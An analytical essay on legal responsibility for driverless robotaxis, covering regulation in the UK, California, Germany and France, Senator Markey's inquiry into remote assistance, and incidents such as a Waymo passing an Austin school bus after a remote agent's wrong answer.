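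California also regulates remote staff through the company. Under the California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text, Article 3.8*, a manufacturer that provides remote support to its deployed cars must meet state requirements for the qualifications and training of remote drivers and assistants.

Texas has moved towards a similar system of permission. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies to get authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department before they carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver, and the department can suspend or revoke that authorisation. Australia's National Transport Commission has proposed a national law under which a single corporate body, the "automated driving system entity", would have a continuing duty to keep the system safe. Making one body responsible leaves less room for argument about who should have acted, but it fits less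 naturally when one company makes the driving system and another runs the trips.

### Passengers who need help

A taxi driver handles emergencies as well as driving. If a passenger collapses, the driver can call an ambulance or head for a hospital, and if one passenger attacks another, the driver can at least stop and shout for help. In a driverless car, somebody else has to do this, even if the driving is faultless. The operating company is the obvious candidate, since a passenger who is unconscious or under threat cannot be expected to do it.

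In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee found the industry's plans for protecting passengers inadequate. It heard no convincing proposals for dealing with an assault, a medical emergency or coercion, and it heard of poor coordination between driverless cars and the emergency services. The committee wants guidance from Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, to require clear plans from operators on passenger safety, accessibility, data sharing and work with emergency crews.

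Coercion is an especially difficult case. A passenger might be travelling against their will with someone who answers the control room's questions for both of them. That passenger may be too afraid to press a help button, and a camera that might reveal the coercion also records every other passenger. The Department for Transport has asked how operators should prevent and respond to crimes inside the vehicle, but it has not yet said what they must do.

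TfL has limited means of enforcing such plans, because the national government issues the permits and TfL can only give or refuse its consent. The committee would prefer TfL to have the licensing power, and urges it to use its consent carefully in the meantime. It also doubts that safety results from American cities will apply to London's complex roads. In its response, techUK said that the committee had given too little weight to the safeguards already in national law, and that local consent works best when it follows the national framework. The two positions are compatible on passenger safety, since a plan for medical emergencies is unlikely to conflict with national rules. They conflict more directly if London uses its consent to reassess whether the cars drive safely enough.

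### When several firms run one service

Much of the case for company responsibility assumes that a single company chooses the routes, holds the data and commands the cars. Waymo mostly fits this, but services planned for London do not. Freenow, a taxi app owned by Lyft, is using the borough of Brent to test about 24 cars made by the Chinese company Baidu, and hopes to offer driverless rides as early as 2027 (Eastern Eye, *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses*). Freenow also plans a British depot, which it thinks could provide jobs in remote vehicle operations. Under the British scheme, Baidu might become the self-driving entity and Freenow the operator, and either could hire a contractor to staff the control room.

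The Department for Transport expects operators to contract out work such as maintenance, data management and perhaps remote operations, but operators will keep the ultimate legal and regulatory responsibility for overseeing trips and meeting the conditions of the licence. If a contractor's employee ignores an alarm, the regulator can still act against the operator, which may then try to recover its losses from the contractor.

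A good reason for this rule is that, if duties moved with the contract, an operating company could hire the cheapest control room available, keep the fares and leave a contractor with few assets to face the regulator. It seems fair to hold the company answerable even for a mistake it could not see, because it chose the contractor and could have set staffing levels, inspected the work and ended the contract.

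Keeping the duty with the operator achieves little if the operator is a booking company that cannot send commands to the car. The department has asked what restrictions or mandatory conditions should apply when operators contract out their functions. A sensible condition would require the operator, or its contractor, to have live data from the car and a tested way to order it to stop. California avoids part of this problem by sending emergency directions to the manufacturer, which is more likely than a ride-hailing partner to be able to send commands to the car.

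Contracts can also divide among several firms the knowledge that makes a company a good candidate for responsibility. A contractor's staff might see cars hesitate at the same junction every evening, while the developer receives only the formal incident reports and the booking company hears only from annoyed passengers, so none of them would see the whole pattern. The British Act allows the government to make sharing safety information, including with private businesses, a condition of authorisation or of an operator's licence. Such a condition could require that the contractor's observations reach the firm that can change the software.

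## The view that remote operators have safety duties of their own

When a car sends a question or an alarm to the control room, one person has to deal with it and may get it wrong. The operating companies mostly hold that these staff advise the car and have no responsibility for safety. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* that they do have a safety responsibility, though often a much narrower one than a driver's. The dispute affects who may do the work, because a recognised safety duty usually brings requirements for licences, training and monitoring.

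### The industry's case

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of companies that develop driverless technology, set out the industry's position in a 2023 best practice on remote assistance, which the French Ministry for Transportation summarises. A remote assistant might confirm or change a planned manoeuvre, classify an unknown object, or mark a street as closed after an emergency, but does not drive. The consortium concludes that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT" (dynamic driving task).

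The companies describe the work in similar terms. *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*, by the journalist Junko Yoshida, reports that Waymo compares it to phoning a friend and that robotaxi companies insist the car makes the final driving decision. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, spoke of "wayfinding intel" and help with identifying objects, according to Koopman's earlier essay *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*.

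There is a good case for leaving the final decision to the car's driving system. The car's sensors are at the scene, while the remote assistant sees delayed video. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist then rides into it, the car should not follow the suggestion. The rule also makes clear who was driving, so a company cannot claim after a crash that an employee had briefly taken over. And it would be unreasonable to expect a driver's vigilance from someone who joins a trip for half a minute, has no brake pedal and may never have seen the street before.

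All of this supports the claim that a remote assistant is not a driver, but the assistant may still have some responsibility for safety. Air traffic controllers, for example, have to take care over what they tell pilots even though they do not fly the planes.

The consortium's own training advice also fits badly with the idea that assistants play no part in safety. It recommends that they learn how the automated system behaves, its operating limits and the local traffic rules. In his conversation with Yoshida, Koopman similarly says that when people ask companies about the qualifications of remote staff, managers talk about their safety records and how closely the company monitors them.

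### Koopman's six roles

Koopman divides the human work around a driverless car into six roles, each of which someone can perform in person or remotely. He thinks asking whether a remote worker is a driver or an assistant is the wrong question. He uses "operator" only for a person who continuously controls at least one part of the driving, such as the steering.

| Role | Robotaxi example | Care it demands |
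|---|---|---|
| Operator | Steers the car from a control room | The same as an ordinary driver |
| Supervisor | Watches a car over a data link, with an emergency stop button | Noticing danger and intervening, even if the car requests nothing |
| Decider | Tells the car whether a stopped vehicle is a school bus | Reasonable care over that one answer |
| Responder | Plans a way out for a stuck car, or deals with the police after a crash | Sound decisions, made quickly enough for the situation |
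| Standby | Waits in the control room for the next request | Staying alert enough to respond in the time required |
| Maintainer | Judges after a malfunction warning whether the car may finish its trip | Accurate diagnosis, so that a car with a dangerous fault does not carry on |

A supervisor has to notice the problem, whereas a decider waits for the car to detect it and send a question. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one won't send a question, so only a supervisor could help, however careful the decider is. Koopman does not claim that every robotaxi has a supervisor.

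A remote operator changes from a decider to a responder when the car needs more than a single judgement, such as whether a light is red or green. A car that requests open-ended help may need a new plan, a repair crew or an ambulance. Koopman treats a stuck car as an incident by definition, because either something has forced it outside its operating limits or its design has a gap.

He also thinks that responding can matter more for safety than the other active roles. After a crash, the responder may have to review the recording to find out whether someone is trapped under the car, because the car has no good sensors there and the crash may have damaged its other sensors. In 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and then pulled over with the person still underneath.

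Whether standby staff can meet their duty depends heavily on their employer. They can arrive sober and rested, but they do not choose how many colleagues share the shift or how fast requests come in. Koopman accepts that this limits their personal accountability. He adds that one person need not be qualified for every role, as long as the company can direct each request to somebody qualified to handle it.

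The scheme leaves some hard cases. Suppose a decider confirms that a lane is open and keeps watching as the car moves off, and a road worker then steps out. The decider had no duty to go on watching. But they have seen the worker and can command the car to stop, and a person in that role who knows of a danger and can prevent it is usually blameworthy for doing nothing. A reasonable rule would require remote staff to act on a danger they see, but not to look for one.

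### Why an answer carries a duty of care

Koopman's central argument concerns deciders, whose responsibility the companies deny most firmly. A car that cannot tell whether a traffic light is red or green might ask a remote assistant. It would have no reason to ask if the reply didn't affect whether it drives into the junction. A careless reply could therefore cause a crash, so the assistant ought to take reasonable care.

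Koopman argues that if a different answer from the remote operator would have changed the car's behaviour, it makes no difference whether the company says the car asked only as a precaution. The risk is real. He recounts in the earlier essay that a Waymo car went through a red light in January 2024 after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command.

The companies' better reply is that a remote assistant's answer can change what the car does without changing how safe it is. If the assistant chooses between two lanes and the car checks both for obstacles, a careless choice may delay the passenger by only a minute. In that case, the car's ability to refuse advice does protect people.

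That power covers only the mistakes that the car can detect. If the car requests help because its software cannot identify the colour of a light, it cannot check the reply. Koopman's argument is therefore stronger when the assistant identifies something the car could not than when the assistant proposes a path that the car can check with its own sensors.

A commenter on Koopman's earlier essay suggested a compromise in which the car would accept that a path was open but still brake hard for anything in it. This would protect a pedestrian whom the car recognised, but it might not protect one whom the assistant had just dismissed as a shadow. Shi and colleagues point out that such advice can lead the system to disregard an object it has detected.

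The usual definition of the driving task also counts against the industry's position. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's rules on testing, includes recognising and classifying objects in that task. A remote assistant who tells the car that a shape is a pedestrian does part of that task. Koopman concludes that remote assistants do at least some of the safety work that human drivers normally do, though not the whole driving task.

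California's rules define a remote driver as someone away from the driver's seat who performs "part or all" of the driving task in real time. Read literally, that definition could cover a remote assistant who classifies an object. California DMV presumably did not intend this, because the rules also define a remote assistant as someone who gives information or advice. The department aligned both definitions with SAE's after the industry complained that the draft rules did not match the SAE standard.

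Shi and colleagues' test depends on how the car uses the human input, and it avoids the puzzle by counting such an assistant as an adviser. But the test only determines who performs the driving task, and someone who doesn't perform that task can still owe a duty of care.

### Germany and France give duties to people who do not drive

Germany accepts the industry's description of the remote adviser but still gives the adviser legal duties. In 2021, its parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow Level 4 cars in regular service and created the role of technical supervisor. According to Shi and colleagues, the supervisor must be a human, and carries out duties that the law assigns to the vehicle's keeper.

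When the car cannot continue, it stops and sends the technical supervisor the information needed to assess the situation. The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes or suggest another. The car must check each suggestion and reject any that might put someone at risk. The supervisor never steers, and Shi and colleagues class the role as remote assistance.

Besides answering questions, the technical supervisor must evaluate the car's reports on the state of its equipment and secure a car that has brought itself to a safe stop. Before the car sets off again, the supervisor must investigate what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary, and document the findings. In Koopman's terms, the job combines the roles of decider and responder with a little of the maintainer's. It includes almost none of the role Koopman calls supervisor, because the technical supervisor has no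 general duty to keep watch. A 2022 ordinance adds rules on qualifications and on delegating tasks to other staff.

A separate ordinance, in force since December 2025 and limited to five years, covers remote driving. Germany can therefore regulate people who drive remotely without deciding whether technical supervisors are also drivers.

France demands more of advisers. Only an authorised person who holds a driving licence for the vehicle's category may intervene remotely. Intervening includes approving manoeuvres, changing routes, switching the automated system on or off, and telling it to perform, change or interrupt a manoeuvre. The French Ministry for Transportation says in non-binding guidance that the system does all the driving throughout and remains responsible for executing each manoeuvre safely. French law therefore requires a driving licence for work that it does not regard as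 driving, which makes sense if the licence is evidence that a person can read a traffic situation.

Unlike Koopman's supervisor, a French supervisor checks that colleagues follow the procedures, and so supervises people more than cars. The advantage is that when something goes wrong, an investigator has to look at the procedures and the supervisor as well as the person who pressed the button.

The ministry also suggests that the company give one person all the information and controls a driver would need when reacting to danger, a decision that takes about a second on average. If two people shared that decision, they might give the car inconsistent instructions. Someone else can talk to passengers or the police. This does not count as remote intervention, but where it affects safety, that person still needs authorisation under the company's safety management system.

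### California's line between drivers and assistants

California distinguishes much more sharply between remote drivers and remote assistants. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the DMV first proposed a dedicated permit for both groups. The final rules of April 2026 require the permit only for remote drivers, while assistants need a valid driving licence. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the DMV has confirmed that a foreign licence counts. Companies may therefore place remote assistance work abroad.

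The same rules give assistants more power than the word "advice" suggests, because assistants must be able to immobilise the car and bring it to a controlled stop. An assistant who sees a car heading for a road crew can therefore intervene, although the committee's account of the rules includes no requirement that the assistant be watching.

The state legislature then considered stricter rules in Senate Bill 1246. According to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), the May 2026 version would have required remote assistants, remote drivers and the technicians who attend incidents to be in the United States and hold a California driving licence. It would also have required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every five passenger cars.

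The committee recommended dropping assistants from the licence requirement because they "do not perform any dynamic driving task", repeating the industry's argument almost word for word. It also noted that a California licence requires state residency, and that the Supreme Court has generally been sceptical of residency rules for jobs. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* likewise objected that the bill treated assistants and drivers alike although their tasks are very different. SEIU, the service workers' union that sponsored the bill, answered that the new jobs should be in the United States because driverless cars were replacing workers there.

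The union's reply is about employment and does not answer the committee's point. A better reply would be that interpreting a traffic light or a police officer's hand signal takes a driver's knowledge even when someone else, or the car itself, is driving, as French law assumes. The case for requiring assistants to be in the country is separate, because a driving licence would not prevent distance from delaying the video or help a court hold a negligent worker overseas responsible.

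The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and its provisions take effect on 1 July 2028. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), has one short section on who may do remote work. It requires a remote driver to be in the United States and to hold a licence "valid for operation in California", of the right class and with any endorsements needed. The section does not mention remote assistants.

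*Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, says remote drivers will need a US licence, but the relevant section of the bill does not specify which country must have issued the licence. Given the DMV's position on foreign licences, someone working in the United States on a foreign licence might qualify.

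In its opening findings, the legislature declares that people "providing remote input" to cars must also be in the country, but the operative section omits them. The definition of a remote driver is also awkward, because it appears in a separate chapter, applies only to that chapter, and mentions only driving done as a fallback, when the system has failed or reached its limits. A company that routinely drove its cars remotely might dispute whether the definition covered it.

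For the other control room staff, the Act places the duties on the manufacturer. It must staff its operations so that remote drivers or assistants can respond immediately whenever someone requests their support with a call or incident. If a commercial car has no steering wheel, pedals or manual override, remote staff must be able to put it in neutral, move it as emergency crews direct, or turn it off. The manufacturer must also "continuously monitor the status" of each car, which existing law already requires. This is the closest California comes to a duty of supervision, but a company could know a car's position, speed and battery level without anyone seeing traffic cones in front of it.

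The Act's civil penalties cover failures such as sending a technician too late or obstructing an emergency for more than 30 minutes, but not a careless answer from a remote assistant.

### The danger of making staff the scapegoats

If remote operators have safety duties, a company may find it convenient to blame them. Critics of automation use the term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement in which a person's main function is to take the blame when the machine fails. Remote operators are easy to blame because they are poorly paid, replaceable and the last people involved in the decision.

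Koopman imagines a teenager in another country, with no driving licence and one day's training, who handles requests from robotaxis while a timer counts down to a reprimand for slowness. A car sends a request about a traffic light and a vague shape in the crosswalk, the teenager presses "proceed", and the car kills a pedestrian. The company chose the training, the timer and the wage. But the teenager also came to work short of sleep and slightly high, which is harder to attribute to the company.

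In that essay Koopman strongly recommends against relying on the accountability of individual assistants. He would rather hold the manufacturer responsible for any negligent driving while the computer is in charge, even if the computer was following bad advice, because it accepted that advice. If the computer cannot handle a situation, he says it should hand over completely to a qualified human driver. In his later essay he gives each worker a duty to perform their role with reasonable care, but he holds the employer accountable too. He also says it is unjust to scapegoat a worker for a way of operating that was unsafe from the start.

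The two essays are compatible if the duty to take care is separate from the duty to pay compensation. A remote assistant can have a duty to pedestrians to check the video carefully, while the company has to compensate a pedestrian who is hurt because the assistant didn't. Koopman wants the companies to settle among themselves how much each pays, so that an injured person does not have to prove whether the human or the software was at fault.

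The worker's duty has two uses even though the company pays either way. It covers misconduct that a well-run company could not have prevented, such as an employee deliberately evading a drug test. It also gives staff a reason to resist bad instructions. An assistant with a recognised duty of care can keep a car waiting until they can tell what is happening, and can challenge the use of a timer to penalise them for the delay.

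The duty could also make staff too cautious. An assistant who feared prosecution might refuse to release a car if they had any doubt, and a car stopped in a live traffic lane is dangerous too. It would therefore be fairer to judge an assistant's answer by what a careful person could have done with the same video, time and training than by its outcome. If no careful person could have answered correctly in those conditions, whoever designed the work is at fault.

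Applying that standard takes good records. Koopman recommends that states require companies to keep training records, test their remote staff periodically, and log who took part in each interaction. Because a log of names alone would mainly help a company find somebody to blame, it should also show what the worker could see, how long they had to respond, and how many other cars were waiting.

California requires companies to provide some of this information in advance. According to the California DMV, a company's safety case for driverless operation must describe what triggers a request for assistance, the response times, the data the assistant receives, the delay on the link and the assistant's training. The regulator can learn from this how the company designed the job, but not what conditions a particular worker faced on a given shift.

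Staffing levels largely determine whether remote staff can work carefully. The committee recommended deleting the proposed staffing ratio from SB 1246, calling the $5,000 penalty for breaching it overly burdensome for a new industry, and the final Act contains no ratio. The duty to respond immediately gives companies a reason to hire enough people, but it could also encourage them to rush their existing staff.

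## How far remote operators influence the driving

The companies say their remote staff only advise the car. Whether that is true depends on how much the staff's answers change what the car does, and the companies hold nearly all the evidence. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, tried to get some of it.

### Senator Markey's inquiry

Senator Edward J. Markey put 14 questions to each of seven companies: Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Nuro, Motional, May Mobility and Aurora, which develops driverless trucks. His office reported the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

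The seven companies were asked how often remote sessions take place, per mile or per trip, and in what share of them the human input alters the car's driving plan. All seven refused to disclose the frequency. Waymo and May Mobility called the figures confidential, and Tesla left the question out of its reply. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote only that the frequency "varies". Motional came closest to answering, reporting that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting past unusual stationary obstacles and that this share has since fallen to about 6 per cent. But Motional did not give the total number of interactions, so the percentages help explain why its cars request help, not how often.

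Waymo argues in its letter that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well the system drives. The car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers, and some requests only concern whether the cabin is clean. That is a reasonable objection to counting requests, but it does not justify withholding the other figure Markey wanted, the share of sessions that alter the driving plan. That figure would separate the cleanliness checks from advice that changes how the car drives.

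According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles a week. With about 43 cars per agent, they could not have watched every car continuously, which fits Waymo's statement that they do not try to.

The same figures put almost no limit on how often the cars might get help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for every 340 miles. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, they would answer a request about every three miles. If they were busy only a twentieth of the time, they would answer one every 57 miles.

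Waymo was also the only company with remote staff abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules and reserves the most complex work, such as responding to collisions, for a team in the United States. All of Motional's remote staff hold American licences, except a few whose disabilities prevent them from getting one. Markey's staff consider a foreign licence no substitute for an American one, because the rules of the road differ between countries. They also found that the delay on the link between car and control room varies widely and that no federal standard covers it.

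The exception to the adviser model was Tesla, whose remote staff may drive the car at up to 10 miles an hour.

The inquiry's evidence consists of what the companies chose to write. Markey's staff did not inspect logs or test the systems, so their report can establish what the companies say they permit, but not what happens in the control rooms. They warn that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, but they don't have data on how often remote operators help.

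In another of the 14 questions, Markey asked for every crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional reported no such crash or near miss. Aurora replied that its staff do not operate the trucks, which does not answer the question. Waymo withheld the information as confidential on 17 February. Two weeks later, federal investigators published an account of a Waymo that had illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer.

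### The school bus in Austin

The account comes from a preliminary file by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), numbered HWY26FH007, does not yet give a cause.

At about 7:55 in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

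The Waymo sent its remote staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and so did the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

Markey's staff wondered whether the agent held an American licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas workers does not explain the mistake. A delay of a fraction of a second also seems an unlikely cause, since the Waymo had stood there long enough for several cars to pass.

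According to Markey's staff, every company said that its system would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin case is good evidence against that broad claim, but much weaker evidence against Waymo's narrower claim that the car also refuses unsafe path suggestions "based on real-time conditions". The NTSB does not mention anything in the Waymo's path, so a check for collisions may have had nothing to refuse. The car had asked whether the school bus's signals were on. The law makes drivers wait whenever they are, because a child might cross.

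It is less certain that the "No" caused the car to move. The order of events strongly suggests it, but Waymo says its cars send requests even in some situations where they could confidently proceed. The defect behind its school bus recall a month earlier could also make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive past, so this car might have set off without any answer. Waymo could test this by replaying the event with the answer changed to "Yes", and then with no answer.

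It is also unclear how many of the cars in the wider pattern of violations were acting on a remote agent's answer. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved on while a student was crossing. Most of the incidents NHTSA is reviewing happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy, and in November the regulator began to examine whether that remedy was adequate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

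Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the NTSB is also investigating a Waymo vehicle's passing manoeuvre on 25 March. The final report may take a long time, since Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected one to take 12 to 24 months.

Remote operators can also have a good reason to tell a car where to go. In Santa Monica, a Waymo braked but still hit a student, who suffered minor injuries, and the car stopped in the traffic lane. According to the NTSB, an agent in Novi called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The advice changed where the car went and probably made the scene safer.

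### When Tesla's staff drive

Tesla's letter describes remote driving as a last resort. A remote operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less and its automated system grants access. Staff can also change the car's path without driving it, or order a "nudge", which moves the car slowly a short distance forwards or backwards.

Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA show that its staff have used the power to drive. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three cases:

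- In July 2025, a car would not move forward. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour.
- In January 2026, a remote operator drove a car into a temporary construction barricade at 9 miles an hour.
- In May 2026, a remote operator was helping a car out of a dead-end road in Houston and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 miles an hour.

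The two earlier crashes happened in Austin with a safety monitor in the car and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. They became public only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash descriptions. By late November, the newsletter Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, had counted five such crashes among the 43 involving Tesla's robotaxis since July 2025. In two of the five, Tesla mentioned a remote operator only in the written description, not in the field for driver type. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox.

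These cases show that some remote staff drive the cars, and that the speed limit has not prevented crashes, though it has probably made them milder. They do not show that remote driving usually goes badly. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, which is to be expected because the reports cover only crashes. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate without knowing how many times its staff took over without a crash.

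Waymo has a more limited tool for a similar purpose. An agent in the United States can prompt a car that has stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at fixed angles. In February, Waymo said that it had never used the tool outside training.

When a car gets into trouble without crashing, the public may have no way to tell who moved it. In February 2026 a Tesla robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat entered a construction site in Austin and got stuck. Yoshida recounts in *Robotaxi’s Million Dollar Question* that the passenger called support and asked the woman who answered whether she could see what was happening. "Oh, I do see this," she said. The car took about four minutes to back up, move forward and get out, while heavy machinery operators made room for it.

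It is unclear whether anyone was driving the car remotely, though Yoshida assumes so and asks who it was. The automated system might have found its own way out or followed a path that a remote operator suggested. The operator might also have sent a series of nudges or steered the car. Tesla's letter to Markey is consistent with all four possibilities, and they could look the same from the street. The support worker's remark shows only that she could see the scene, and she may not have had the controls.

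The same uncertainty arose when another Tesla robotaxi drove through a row of plastic bollards, and TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* could not establish whether a remote operator had authorised it. If the system decided alone, the remedy is better software or mapping, but if an operator approved the move, Tesla also needs to review what the operator saw and their training.

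### Who has the last word

All seven companies give the car some power to refuse its remote staff, but their letters describe that power differently.

| Company | What remote staff may do | What the company says about the car's power to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | It acts on a suggestion only if it can do so safely |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones outside the car's pre-approved behaviour | It can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion |
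| Motional | Approve the car's plan, suggest another path, or direct the car to move or stop | It will not proceed if it detects a safety risk |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | It overrides input that could create a safety risk |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car, or drive it slowly | It must grant access before anyone can drive it |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | It refuses path suggestions that are unsafe |
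| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | It decides whether and how to follow guidance |

In May Mobility's description, a remote worker can approve something outside the car's pre-approved behaviour. This approval lets the car do what it would not have done alone, although the car can still reject it.

In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) consider when the human should be able to overrule the car. They designed a tablet screen from which a remote operator guides a car with commands such as "Bypass from Left", and tried it on 14 people who had operated vehicles remotely or developed systems for doing so. The participants worked through a police roadblock, heavy traffic at a junction, and an obstacle in the road. All but one thought guiding a car by such commands was realistic and desirable, but four preferred a steering wheel and pedals for the busy junction.

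Tener and Lanir argue that the transfer of control between car and human is clear when a person drives remotely, but less clear when the person gives a command and the car carries it out. In one of their examples, an animal blocks the lane and the car will not go round it because that would mean crossing a continuous line. The remote operator should be able to permit the crossing. In another, the operator tells the car to keep going but there is a wall ahead, so the car should refuse.

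From these they draw the general rule that the human should prevail over a "logical constraint", such as a road marking or a shadow that the car has mistaken for an object. If there is a clear physical obstacle, such as a wall or a deep puddle, the car should prevail.

The rule works well when both sides agree on what is in front of the car. If they disagree about whether a dark shape is a shadow or a puddle, they have to settle that before they can apply the rule. The rule also gives the wrong result in Austin. A stop arm on the far side of the road is a legal signal and does not physically block the car, so under the rule the human's decision would prevail even though it was wrong.

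A better rule would take account of what happens if the human is mistaken. Crossing a line to pass an animal is fairly safe if the car can see that the other lane is empty, because the car can then check for the danger the line is meant to prevent. But it cannot check whether a school bus is hiding a child who has not yet stepped out. Before going, the car could require a second person to confirm the answer, or it could wait until the bus moves off, which would cause almost no inconvenience if the car is empty.

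Another option is to let the car proceed only when both its own assessment and the human's are that the way is clear. This is safer than letting either decide alone only if the two assessments are independent. If the car treats the way as clear because the human has just said so, the decision rests on the human's judgement alone. That may be what happened in Austin.

Tener and Lanir's experiment did not test their rule. The participants clicked through 175 still screens, and without live feedback from a moving car they had trouble understanding who was in control. One thought control had passed to the passenger. Others did not know whether "Progress Slowly" would move the car a fixed distance or keep it rolling. A remote operator who misunderstands a command may influence the driving in ways neither they nor the designer intended.

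### The records that would settle the question

Three figures would show how far remote staff influence the driving, provided that companies reported them separately for each kind of request.

The number of answered requests per mile would show how much the service relies on people. This count should exclude requests that the car resolves before anyone replies. Companies would also need to report how many answers changed the car's path or released it from a stop, because one answer about a school bus's stop arm matters more than ten about litter on the back seat.

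The share of wrong answers that the car refuses would test the companies' main assurance better than the share of all advice it refuses. A car that refuses one suggestion in a thousand may have excellent advisers, or it may be poor at catching their mistakes. Waymo says it validates in every software release that the car refuses unsafe paths, so it must already have some results. It could publish them, along with results for wrong answers about signs and signals.

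The number of errors per request would show how reliable the staff are. To measure it, someone would have to check a random sample of answers against the recordings, because most mistakes do no harm and so don't appear in crash reports. Even a low error rate could matter in a large fleet. If staff answered 100,000 safety-related requests a week and got one in 10,000 wrong, the cars would receive ten wrong answers a week.

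The companies could already produce much of this information. Waymo logs every interaction and breaks down its requests by city and time of day. May Mobility records its staff's screens and every proposal they make. Tesla logs all remote actions and audits a selection of sessions each week.

The companies object that competitors could learn from the figures, and May Mobility adds that the figures would be misleading because no two companies count the same way. A regulator could meet the objection about competitors by collecting the details confidentially and publishing annual totals. May Mobility's point is a good reason for the regulator to define the terms first.

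Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and promised a bill with reporting requirements for remote assistance (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The AV Safety Data Act, which he had introduced in January, would make companies report miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The mileage would help calculate the rate of requests for remote help, but the figures would not include the number of requests or measure the quality of the operators' answers.

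## Whether an occupant or a remote operator can act in time

Better records could show how often remote staff change what a car does, but not whether they or a passenger could stop a car in time to avoid hitting somebody. A duty to intervene is fair only if the person can meet it, because otherwise people could be blamed for crashes they had no real chance to prevent. Passengers and remote operators may both fail to act in time because their attention has lapsed. Remote operators may also be too late because video and commands take time to travel, or because too many cars need them at once.

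### Watching for something that almost never happens

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin cite a German rate of one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h would have an injury accident about once every 29,200 hours. A remote operator who watched one car for 2,000 working hours a year would see one about every 15 years. An operator who watched ten cars would face one about every year and a half, but would have to be looking at the right screen to respond.

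The figure is for human drivers, so the wait would be longer with a safer driverless car. But it counts only accidents that injured someone. A watcher would have somewhat more to notice, because they could also catch harmless mistakes, such as the car entering an empty closed lane.

Some passengers fall asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes Ditto Kasendar's late ride home from a birthday party in Los Angeles. He remembers soft music playing, and then firefighters opening the door to ask if he was OK.

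In takeover experiments, the participant usually lets the car drive, often while doing something else, and takes control when the car gives an alert. This is easier than noticing a danger unprompted. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on such takeovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. Takeover time runs from the alert to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In an earlier analysis of 520 cases, cited in the review, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 38 metres in 2.72 seconds.

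Some people take much longer than the average. In one of the reviewed studies, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, and their times varied widely. Drivers can also take longer in heavy traffic. In another study, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

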